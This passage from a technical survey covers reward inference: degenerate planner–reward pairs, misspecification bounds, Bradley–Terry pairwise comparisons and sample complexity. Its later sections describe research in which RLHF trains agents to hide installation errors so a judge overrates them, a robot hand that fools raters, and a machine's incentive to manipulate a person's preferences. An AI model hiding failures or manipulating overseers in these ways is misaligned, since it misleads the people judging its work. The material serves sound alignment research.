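| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 is higher than 0 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 is lower than 0 |

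The same constructions work for any policy in any number of states. They pair the indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything, the greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, and the anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward.

A machine that maximises the zero reward may do anything. A machine that maximises the greedy planner's reward copies the person, including their mistakes, so it goes left. A machine that maximises the anti-greedy planner's reward avoids whatever the person does. At this fork, that leads it to the coffee, but it would go the wrong way whenever the person remembered the right one.

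### Why a preference for short descriptions doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple an explanation is by the Kolmogorov complexity of its planner and reward function. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. Given the policy, each of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few more symbols to write down. The indifferent planner is the instruction "return π", and the greedy planner is a loop that keeps the action with the highest reward so far. So all three pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

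How close the degenerate pairs are to the shortest pair that fits depends on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the mixed-up coffee lover as the single symbol 0 and make every other pair extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if the operations that turn any pair into a degenerate one, or into its negative, add at most c bits. They prove that in such a language each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest pair that fits. However, there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and whether c is small in the languages people use is a matter of judgement.

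The same method produces the opposite of any proposed reward function. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. So every explanation in which a person loves coffee has a counterpart in which they hate it, and the lengths of the two differ by at most c bits. At the fork, the opposite explanation is that the person hates coffee and walks away from the machine without making any mistake. If the person usually finds the coffee, the opposite explanation is that they hate it and nearly always fail to avoid it.

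In most learning problems, enough data eventually outweigh a preference for short rules, but here they can't, because all the pairs that fit predict the same behaviour. If the learner halves a pair's prior probability for every extra bit, and the true pair is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, the degenerate one will remain 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable however much data the learner sees.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is longer than the degenerate pairs. This is the only step they do not prove, because a proof would need a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair, which would already come close to solving the problem. Their evidence is mostly psychological. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's planner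 would have to include the sizes of many such effects, whereas the degenerate pairs imply the same amount of error in every situation.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Describing a person's mistakes therefore seems to require deciding what counts as a mistake, which their behaviour doesn't settle.

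Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Limiting the complexity of the reward function still allows the indifferent pair, and limiting the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy one. Requiring both to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but would still allow a pair that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem if planners can read the program for a reward function.

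### Could the true explanation be the shortest after all?

Critics reply that the conjecture may be false. Every degenerate pair contains a copy of the policy, and the shortest description of the policy might be the true planner applied to the true reward function. The true pair would then be slightly shorter than the degenerate ones, however complicated human biases are. The psychological evidence suggests only that the true pair is long, not that it is longer than the shortest program for the policy.

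The critics also argue that the same reasoning would count against physics. The history of the universe fits the laws of nature applied to some initial conditions, but also an empty beginning plus a "law" that lists every event. Few people conclude from this that physicists are wrong to prefer simple theories.

This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the opposite reward function. Even if the true pair is the shortest, its negative is at most c bits longer. If the difference is 3 bits, the preference for short descriptions favours the true pair by only 8 to 1, and watching the person for longer never improves those odds. A physicist can make predictions with either of two theories that agree about every event, but someone who wants to help a person needs to know which of two opposite reward functions is correct, because they call for opposite actions. *Preferences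 as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar distinction between attributing aims to people in order to predict them and attributing preferences in order to satisfy them.

The critics' hypothesis also requires human behaviour to come from something like a reward function and a planner. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano instead describes human decisions as the product of a "complicated mess" of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants a wide open problem even for this learner.

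A perfect model of an expert only reproduces the expert, although engineers normally judge a model by how well it predicts. To do better than the expert, a machine has to drop parts of the expert's behaviour, and the model of the expert's errors determines which parts. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". A simple error model is good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational, but he doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

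### Assumptions that people already share

Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. His example is a hand of poker in which Alice has a full house. Bob is betting very confidently, but he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely. Alice may call because she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and judges from his manner that he has the tens.

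Alice's friends could find out whether she wants love or money by watching how she responds to Bob's flirting or by listening to what she confides. Armstrong accepts this but points out that the friends already assume a great deal about how people's wants show in their behaviour. Without those assumptions, an Alice who wants love could act in every situation exactly like one who wants money.

Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind *normative assumptions*. People largely share them. For example, they tend to agree about who is angry and to believe that drink impairs judgement. Armstrong hopes that a learner can take these assumptions from people and use them to interpret behaviour.

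A learner with such assumptions can also look inside the process that produces a decision. For example, two programs might play Alice's hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call here, but the first program's goal is to win money and the second's is to lose. Looking inside reveals this difference only if the number labelled as the chance of winning really is an estimate of that chance, and quantities in a brain are not labelled.

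In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter objects that the assumptions people make about each other are just as hard to identify as their preferences. Armstrong agrees that extracting them is no easier, but he doesn't think the task is impossible.

Even a plausible assumption about people's errors may be wrong. One idea in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* amounts to treating everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. But people may say they want to work out their values alone when they would have been better off listening to a machine's arguments.

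The choice of assumptions can also give a machine an incentive to change people. An advertiser can manipulate someone into buying a product and then treat the purchase as proof that they wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a machine that can make a person pursue a new reward function. Suppose the machine assigns a 1 percent probability to the person really wanting what they pursue after the change. Leaving the person alone is worth 10. After the change, their behaviour is worth 200 by the new reward function but 9 by the old one. The expected value of interfering is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91, so a machine that maximises expected reward will interfere, even though it assigns a 99 percent probability to this making the person worse off.

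### What a slightly wrong planner costs

Most IRL methods assume a particular planner. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out when a learner that assumes the wrong planner can still infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, given unlimited data.

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no such guarantee for any other planner. But a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If someone picks the best of three actions 40 percent of the time and the others 35 and 25 percent, the learner will identify the best one, whatever causes the errors. The guarantee fails if a bias leads the person to choose a worse action most often, as at the fork, and systematic biases tend to do this.

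Ranking all policies correctly requires much stronger assumptions. The person must be Boltzmann-rational, and the learner may be wrong only about β. Under the maximum-causal-entropy model, the learner may likewise be wrong only about the weight on unpredictability. None of these models allows for a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about where actions lead.

In those results, any difference in the best policies counts as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error instead. Their distance between two reward functions is 0 if both rank all policies the same way and 1 if the rankings are opposite. They prove that any error in the assumed discount rate, or in where actions are assumed to lead, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. At that distance,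 the two reward functions, in standard form, point 60 degrees apart.

The five-square corridor shows how such a small mistake can matter. Suppose the person walks straight to the coffee with a discount rate of 0.9, while the learner assumes 0.91. Potential shaping for a rate of 0.91 changes no behaviour at that rate, so the learner could infer the true rewards plus such shaping, with a potential of Φ on square 4. At the true rate, each round trip from square 3 to square 4 and back then earns 0.91Φ − 0.9Φ = 0.01Φ. From square 3, repeating this trip for ever is worth about 0.053Φ, while fetching the coffee is worth 0.9 + 0.01Φ. If Φ is above about 21, a machine that plans with these rewards at the true rate will never fetch the coffee.

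If the learner assumes a rate of 0.901, Φ has to exceed about 211. A learner restricted to moderate rewards would avoid the problem in this corridor, as with small changes in the environment. Skalse and Abate mention restricting the reward function as a possible remedy, but warn that the true reward function has to satisfy the restrictions too.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can almost reverse the inferred preferences. This applies to every planner whose output varies continuously with the rewards, including the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models. For example, in the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who values one of two options 0.01 more than the other picks it 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite taste picks it 49.75 percent of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to mistake one person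 for the other. The distance between their preferences is the largest possible because it doesn't depend on how strong the preferences are, even though either person would lose only 0.01 by getting the wrong option.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their learner chooses the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most probable under the assumed planner. They measure that planner's error with the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

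Hong and colleagues first give a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a true planner that is almost identical to the assumed one but makes the squared error in the inferred reward parameters more than half the largest possible. However, this planner differs from the assumed one at exactly the actions in the data, and a human bias is unlikely to take that form.

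If the planners satisfy a condition called *strong log-concavity*, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the average divergence, where c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. Suppose the assumed planner predicts that a person will take the better of two options 90 percent of the time, but the person does so only 80 percent. The divergence is 0.044, so with c = 0.09 the squared error is at most about 1. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 would estimate the difference in value as 1.39 instead of 2.20, a squared error of 0.66. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people should lead to better estimates of their rewards.

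The condition roughly requires that once increasing a reward parameter has made an option less attractive, increasing it further never makes the option more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it. In their experiments on grid mazes and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, small divergences did not lead to large reward errors, either with simulated biases or with a bias derived from human demonstrations.

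Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume the data single out one reward function, which is false in most real cases. They add that two reward functions can be very close numerically and still rank all policies in opposite orders. The hopeful result is therefore most useful for tasks with a few well-chosen features, where the data can determine the weights. It is much less reassuring when the reward function could be almost anything.

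### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it. They simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad locations, where a step could slip sideways. Some overestimated or underestimated the risk of slipping, and others looked only a few steps ahead.

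Another group had inconsistent time preferences, like someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but takes the $100 once day 30 arrives. On the grid, such a person may set out for a large reward and stop at a smaller one on the way. A learner that assumed consistent planning could infer that the person had wanted the smaller reward all along.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner and then searched for rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour. They assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. This wasn't enough to identify the rewards, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the true rewards for some tasks and could study the person's planning there. In the other, the learner favoured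 planners close to the optimal one.

Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned only approximately, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions about the person did better than the learned one, even when the learner had some of the true rewards. Better networks could reduce these errors, but the learner would still need known rewards or an assumption that people are roughly competent.

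A person's bias can even be useful to an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward that is. An observer who assumes the person is rational may also conclude that they don't much mind falling into the hole.

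## What pairwise comparisons reveal

An observer who doesn't know how a person errs can't separate the person's values from their mistakes. Engineers who use RLHF get around this by assuming a formula for the mistakes people make when choosing between two options. Suppose the formula is exactly right and one judge, who sees both options in full, makes all the choices.

The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the judge values option A at v_A and option B at v_B, they choose A with probability

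P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B))).

Options of equal value each win half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73 percent chance, and a difference of about 2.2 gives it 90 percent. The learner can also use the formula in reverse. If the judge chooses A in a share p of many repeated choices, then

v_A − v_B = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Differences in value add up, so the learner doesn't need to see every pair. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, A is worth 1 more than B and 3.2 more than C, so it should beat C 96 percent of the time. If A instead beats C only 90 percent of the time, no set of values fits the judge's choices. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), engineers who fit the model may not recover the judge's actual preferences, because those preferences may lack the structure the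 model assumes.

### Mistakes show how much the options differ

As with Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, how often a judge errs reveals how much the options differ in value, while a judge who never errs reveals only which option is better. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons of this kind therefore determine more about a reward function than noiseless ones.

Pairwise choices reveal the size of a difference in value only if the chooser picks the worse option reasonably often. Liu and colleagues show that the information in one choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option, so a choice with a nearly certain outcome teaches the learner little. If the true difference in value is 1, a hundred choices between the same two options give an estimate with a standard error of 0.23. If it is 5, there is a 51 percent chance that the better option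 wins all hundred, in which case a difference of 50 fits the data better than the true one.

The judge's errors must also be independent each time. A person who sees the same pair a hundred times will remember their answer, so in practice the learner has to pool different pairs with similar features. If many judges supply the choices, 73 percent may be the share who always prefer A.

### Order without size

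*Ordinal* data give only the order of options, while *cardinal* data also give the relative size of the differences. The distinction matters when chance is involved. Suppose that A is best, C is worst and B lies between them, and we want to know whether a sure B is better than an even gamble between A and C. If the values of A, B and C are 10, 8 and 0, the gamble is worth 5, so B is better. If they are 10, 2 and 0, the gamble is still worth 5, so the gamble is better. The order is the same in both cases, so noiseless choices among A, B and C cannot show whether B is better than the gamble, however many are observed.

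Under the Bradley–Terry model, choice frequencies can show whether a sure B is better than an even chance of A or C, because the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, B is 2.2 above C and the gamble is 1.6 above C, so the sure B is better. If the two frequencies are swapped, the gamble is better.

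A judge who never errs can still reveal the relative sizes of differences in value by choosing between gambles. If they are indifferent between getting B for certain and an 80 percent chance of A with C otherwise, B's value lies 80 percent of the way from C's to A's. Choices between sums can also help, since a judge who would rather have two of B than one each of A and C must value B above the midpoint between A and C.

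### What unlimited comparisons leave open

In language-model training, the judge usually compares two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the value of every answer to that prompt changes no comparison, so the learned values could be off by a different amount for each prompt. This doesn't matter if the system only has to choose among answers to a single prompt.

Pairwise comparisons can't show whether a system's best answer is good enough. Suppose the system should call a human whenever that answer is worth less than 0. The values 3 and 1 for two answers fit the comparisons exactly as well as −3 and −5, so the system can't learn from the comparisons when to call. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes this point about requirements for a minimum level of welfare. A requirement to beat an existing system by some margin avoids the problem, because any number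 added to both systems' values cancels.

The same ambiguity affects some training methods. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes learners that favour reward functions with a high achievable return, which encourages exploration. Without a fixed zero, this preference is meaningless, because adding a constant to the reward function can raise the return without limit. The remedy is to subtract the average reward of a fixed reference policy's answers.

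Skalse and colleagues work out what remains undetermined about the reward function when the judge compares whole sequences of actions, or parts of them, by total discounted reward. In the noisy cases, they assume the learner knows β.

| Unlimited choices between | Judge's errors | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of any length | Bradley–Terry | rewards for impossible steps |
| Complete courses of action | Bradley–Terry | potential shaping, with one potential for all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps |
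| Stretches of any length | none | rewards for impossible steps and the unit of reward; in some environments, everything about single-step rewards except their order and which are zero |
| Complete courses of action | none | at least the same shaping, the unit of reward and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Gambles over complete courses | none | the same shaping, the unit of reward and rewards for unreachable steps |

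The first row has so little ambiguity because the judge can compare a single step with an empty stretch, which is worth 0. We can then calculate the reward for that step directly from how often the judge prefers it.

Comparisons can also resolve an ambiguity that demonstrations can't. If an action leads to x or y with equal probability, no demonstration can distinguish rewards of 1 and 1 from rewards of 11 and −9. A judge who compares x with y chooses each half the time in the first case and almost always chooses x in the second. Potential shaping is harmless as long as the discount rate stays the same, so a learner with noisy comparisons of complete trajectories can plan safely even where actions have new consequences, provided that every step it might take was reachable in the old environment.

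Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the goal is only to find a best policy for the old environment. The exception is noiseless comparison data in environments with chance events, because the order of outcomes doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

### If the noise curve is wrong

Choice frequencies reveal the sizes of gaps in value only through the assumed curve, and Skalse and colleagues stress that under many other kinds of noise, choices reveal no cardinal information. Suppose the judge picks the wrong option 10 percent of the time through carelessness, regardless of the options. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90 percent of the time. A learner that applied the assumed curve only to neighbouring pairs would conclude that both gaps were 2.2, although the frequencies reflect only the order.

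Less obvious errors can also change decisions. Suppose A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 99.9 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B lies 87 percent of the way from C to A. If the judge's errors follow a normal curve instead, B lies 83 percent of the way. Offered a choice between a sure B and an 85 percent chance of A with C otherwise, a machine would take B under the Bradley–Terry model and the gamble under the normal model. C would beat A about four times in 10,000 choices under the Bradley–Terry model and about once under the normal model, so it would take tens of thousands of choices between A and C to tell which model is right.

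Some conclusions hold for any curve in which the probability of choosing one option over another rises with the difference in their values. If B beats C more often than A beats B, then B is closer in value to A than to C, and is worth more than an even gamble between A and C. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes fitting the curve together with the values instead of assuming its exact shape in advance. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) studies reinforcement learning when the curve is unknown.

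Both approaches still assume that only the difference in value affects how often the judge picks one answer over the other. Given two answers that are identical except for a typing error in one, a judge might pick the clean one 99 percent of the time, but pick a correct answer over a wrong one on a difficult topic only 90 percent of the time. The model would assign a value of 4.6 to avoiding the typing error and 2.2 to being correct, even though the typing error was merely easier to spot. The learner could discover this mistake by asking the judge to compare a correct answer containing the typing error with a clean but wrong one.

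A model can fit a judge's choices perfectly and still get the judge's values wrong. Suppose a judge compares rescue plans and chooses one that saves N people over one that saves M with probability N/(N + M). The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices exactly if saving N people is worth ln N. A learner would then rate saving 1,000 people for certain as equal to an even gamble between saving 100 and 10,000. But the judge may count every life equally and find large numbers hard to compare, in which case the gamble is worth 5,050 lives. The learner has assumed that the values it inferred from the judge's mistakes can also be averaged over a gamble, and no choice between sure outcomes can test that assumption.

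### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Researchers usually assume that a person's choice between two short clips of behaviour depends on the sum of the rewards in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that this model can fail to identify good policies in three settings, even with unlimited data.

Even a judge who never errs can give the same comparisons under different value functions. In one example, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either a prize or −10, with equal chance. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if the prize is 9. The judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so these comparisons don't reveal which action is better on average.

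The model also fails, with or without noise, in tasks that can end at different times. In such tasks, adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy, as in the five-square corridor. But it raises the sums for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem because their judge also compares stretches of different lengths.

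If each clip contains only one step, the judge's choices don't depend on the discount rate. They may show that a reward of 2 is better than a reward of 1, but not whether a reward of 2 after two steps is better than a reward of 1 now. The delayed reward is worth 1.62 now at a discount rate of 0.9 but only 0.5 at a rate of 0.5, so waiting is better only in the first case. The best-known language-model applications treat each answer as a single step.

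Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the clip with the lower regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible behaviour. Where every action has a certain result, a clip's regret is

(best total from its first state) − (rewards in the clip + best total from its last state).

If a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its destination, a clip of two steps towards the destination and a clip of two steps away from it both have a reward sum of −2. The summed-reward model therefore predicts an even split between them. Their regrets are 0 and 4 respectively, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

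With this model, the learner can identify the best policies even if the judge never errs. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is a best action, so the clips at the top of the judge's ranking reveal the best actions in every state. But the judge has to know these actions already, and the learner may get no more than it would from watching someone act optimally. The proof requires only that the learned reward has the same best policies as the true reward in the same environment, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguities that arise when the environment changes. In tasks with chance events, the model also assumes that people prefer a good decision with an unlucky result to a bad decision with a lucky one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how researchers ask the question.

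The researchers tested both models on people who controlled a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had small costs or rewards. After learning these amounts, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

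The regret model predicted held-out choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the two models typically gave people's actual choices probabilities of about 57 and 54 percent, so neither predicted them very well. When trained on roughly 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but with about 180 or more, both models always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it led to worse driving than random actions. The researchers also told participants what everything was worth, so the experiment tested how known values produce choices, not whether people's own values have this form.

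### How many comparisons a reward model needs

Even with the right choice model, the learner has to estimate the values from a limited number of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and choose the weights that make the judge's choices most probable. They measure the error in the estimated value difference for each pair in the data and average the squares of these errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, this average is at most a constant times

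(d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n),

where n is the number of comparisons and γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest difference the model allows. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. If the largest difference rises from 2.2 to 5, γ falls from 0.09 to 0.0066, and the guarantee requires about 180 times as many. Chen and colleagues report a regret bound for learners that collect comparisons as they go, which also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

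The bound applies to the kinds of pairs in the data, but a system that optimises the learned reward may choose something quite different from the options in those pairs. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four options in which this goes badly wrong.

| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

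The judge compares options 1 and 2 in every round except one, when it compares options 2 and 3. Only that comparison gives information about feature 1, and the judge gets it wrong with probability 0.27. When that happens, the learner thinks feature 1 is good and chooses option 1 or 2, which is worth at least 1 less than option 4. The expected regret therefore never falls below 0.27, however many times the judge compares options 1 and 2.

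A cautious learner does much better on the same data. It rates each option, relative to a familiar one such as option 3, by the lowest value still plausible given the data. Options 1 and 2 get poor ratings because the weight of feature 1 is so uncertain. Option 4 differs from option 3 only in feature 2, whose weight the many comparisons of options 1 and 2 have measured accurately. Zhu and colleagues prove that the regret of such a learner falls in proportion to 1/√n, provided the data cover the features of the best option well. They add that their analysis gives a reason for the RLHF penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour.

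*Coverage* describes how well the comparisons represent the responses the system will eventually give (the target responses). *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a number C, the largest ratio of any feature combination's variance in the target responses to its variance in the data. If the only feature is an apology, which occurs in half of the target responses but in one of every 1,000 responses in the data, C is about 250, so coverage is poor even though the data include responses both with and without an apology.

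Kim and colleagues prove that, with a fixed set of comparisons, the number needed to reach an error of ε in the weights grows as C/ε² in the worst case. If the learner can keep asking the judge about new responses from its latest model, C ln(1/ε) comparisons are enough. Ignoring constants and other factors, C = 250 and ε = 0.01 give 2.5 million comparisons in the first case and about 1,150 in the second.

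Finding out which of two options is better can take far fewer comparisons than measuring how much better it is. If the options differ by 1, a majority vote over 100 choices is wrong less than three times in 100,000, even though the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.23. If they differ by only 0.01, reducing the chance of a wrong majority to 1 percent takes more than 200,000 choices, but following a wrong majority then loses only 0.01 in value. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, for a fixed class of models and under certain conditions, expected regret falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate. A guarantee that holds for every gap, however small, can't improve that quickly.

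*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) likewise reports that the number of comparisons needed depends on the gap between options and on how well the comparisons connect them. If judges compare formal answers only with formal ones and casual answers only with casual ones, their judgements never reveal which style is better. A few comparisons between the two groups would put all the answers on one scale, but errors in those few would affect every inferred comparison between the groups.

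Longer courses of action need more data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a regret bound whose leading term grows as H²√(C/n), where H is the number of steps and C again measures coverage. Going by that term, doubling the number of steps requires 16 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

The bound of Zhu and colleagues assumes fixed features, but engineers often also train the network that produces them. When Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to rewards that aren't weighted sums of fixed features, an error term remains that doesn't shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that if the model is misspecified, meaning that no reward function in the learner's class is right, the resulting error may persist however many comparisons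 the judge makes.

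## Judges who see part of the case, disagree or have no settled preference

A learner can have the right formula for a judge's mistakes and still infer the wrong values, because the judge may be wrong about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers believed it was holding the ball and rated it well, so the training encouraged this unwanted behaviour.

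### Judging from a log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF learns from a judge who sees only part of the case. In their model, the judge sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind it. The judge values the observation at the average value of the possible events, weighted by that belief, and then chooses between observations by the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the judge had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns how good each course of events looks to the judge, and it trains the system to produce events that look good to the judge.

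One of their examples is a software agent that has to install CUDA, a package for graphics processors. The agent can install it normally or add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with a hidden error is worth −10, and no attempt is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it never tried, so the judge values that log at −2.

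| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | 0 | 4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2 |

RLHF would train this agent to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this pattern *deceptive inflation*, in which the system looks better than the best policy would and the judge overestimates its performance by more. A more suspicious judge, who put the chance of a hidden failure above 50 percent, would prefer the normal installation.

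Suspicion can cause the opposite problem, which they call *overjustification*. The agent gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating its performance. In their second example, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python library, leaves nothing in the log, while a failure produces an error message. The agent can also request a long log, which the judge dislikes reading. The values are as before, except that a success with a long log is worth only 8. Normal installation is still best, averaging 2.5 against 1.5 for the long log.

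Normal installation never looks best, however much the judge trusts an empty log. Skipping the job always leaves an empty log, while a normal installation leaves one only when it works. A judge who thinks an empty log has a 10 percent chance of meaning success values it at 1, so the agent scores higher with the long log. If the judge puts the chance at 90 percent, the value rises to 9 and the agent scores higher by not installing NumPy. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, standard RLHF produced the same two mistakes at these levels of trust.

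They prove that at least one of the two patterns must appear whenever RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the judge's average overestimate, minus the judge's average underestimate. So if a suboptimal policy looks better than an optimal one, the judge must overestimate the suboptimal policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

### Crediting feedback to what the judge believed

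More comparisons of the same kind don't help, since all of these mistakes occur even with unlimited data. Knowing the judge's beliefs helps in some cases. Lang and colleagues prove that a learner who knows these beliefs can determine the value of every course of events, up to a constant and changes that average to zero under the judge's belief for every observation.

Such changes exist in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge believes that 20 percent of these logs come from an agent that suppressed errors, the feedback determines only the average, 0.8 × (success without suppression) + 0.2 × (success with suppression) = 10. Values of 10 and 10 fit, but so do 5 without suppression and 30 with it, and a learner that inferred the second pair would suppress errors. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity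 changes which policy is best.

In the NumPy example, no such change is possible when the total is a sum of the rewards of separate states, so the feedback determines the values. Lang and colleagues simulated each example in two settings. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the judge's beliefs found it in three of the four cases, once by what they consider luck. They also prove that where no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

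People rarely assign probabilities to whole courses of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs by features. A case contains a certain amount of each feature, but the judge may believe it contains different amounts. The judge's score is the sum of the believed amounts, each multiplied by the value the judge places on that feature. A learner that knows both the real and the believed amounts can infer the value of every case if each real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations the judge believed they saw.

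For example, suppose a judge gives a working program a score of 1 without noticing its security flaw. If the judge never notices a flaw in any program, the learner can't infer the value of flaws from the scores and could even treat them as good. But if the judge notices the flaw in another program with the same features and gives it a score of −4, the learner can infer that a flaw counts for −5 and correct the first score to −4.

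The correction works only if the learner knows that the first program has a flaw and that the judge missed it. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to specify such knowledge exactly. They prove that a broader model can replace the true one if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may need more varied feedback. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

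Defenders of current practice can reply that judges learn how the system behaves. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value coincide if the judge knows the system's policy exactly and reasons perfectly, though they call this case unrealistic. If the CUDA agent always suppresses errors, every log without a CUDA message comes from a run that failed. A judge who knew this would value such a log at −10 and would not overrate error suppression. Occasional inspections of the full record could help judges learn this, but they take more work as tasks get longer, and they fail if the inspector can't understand the record.

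### Votes from people who differ

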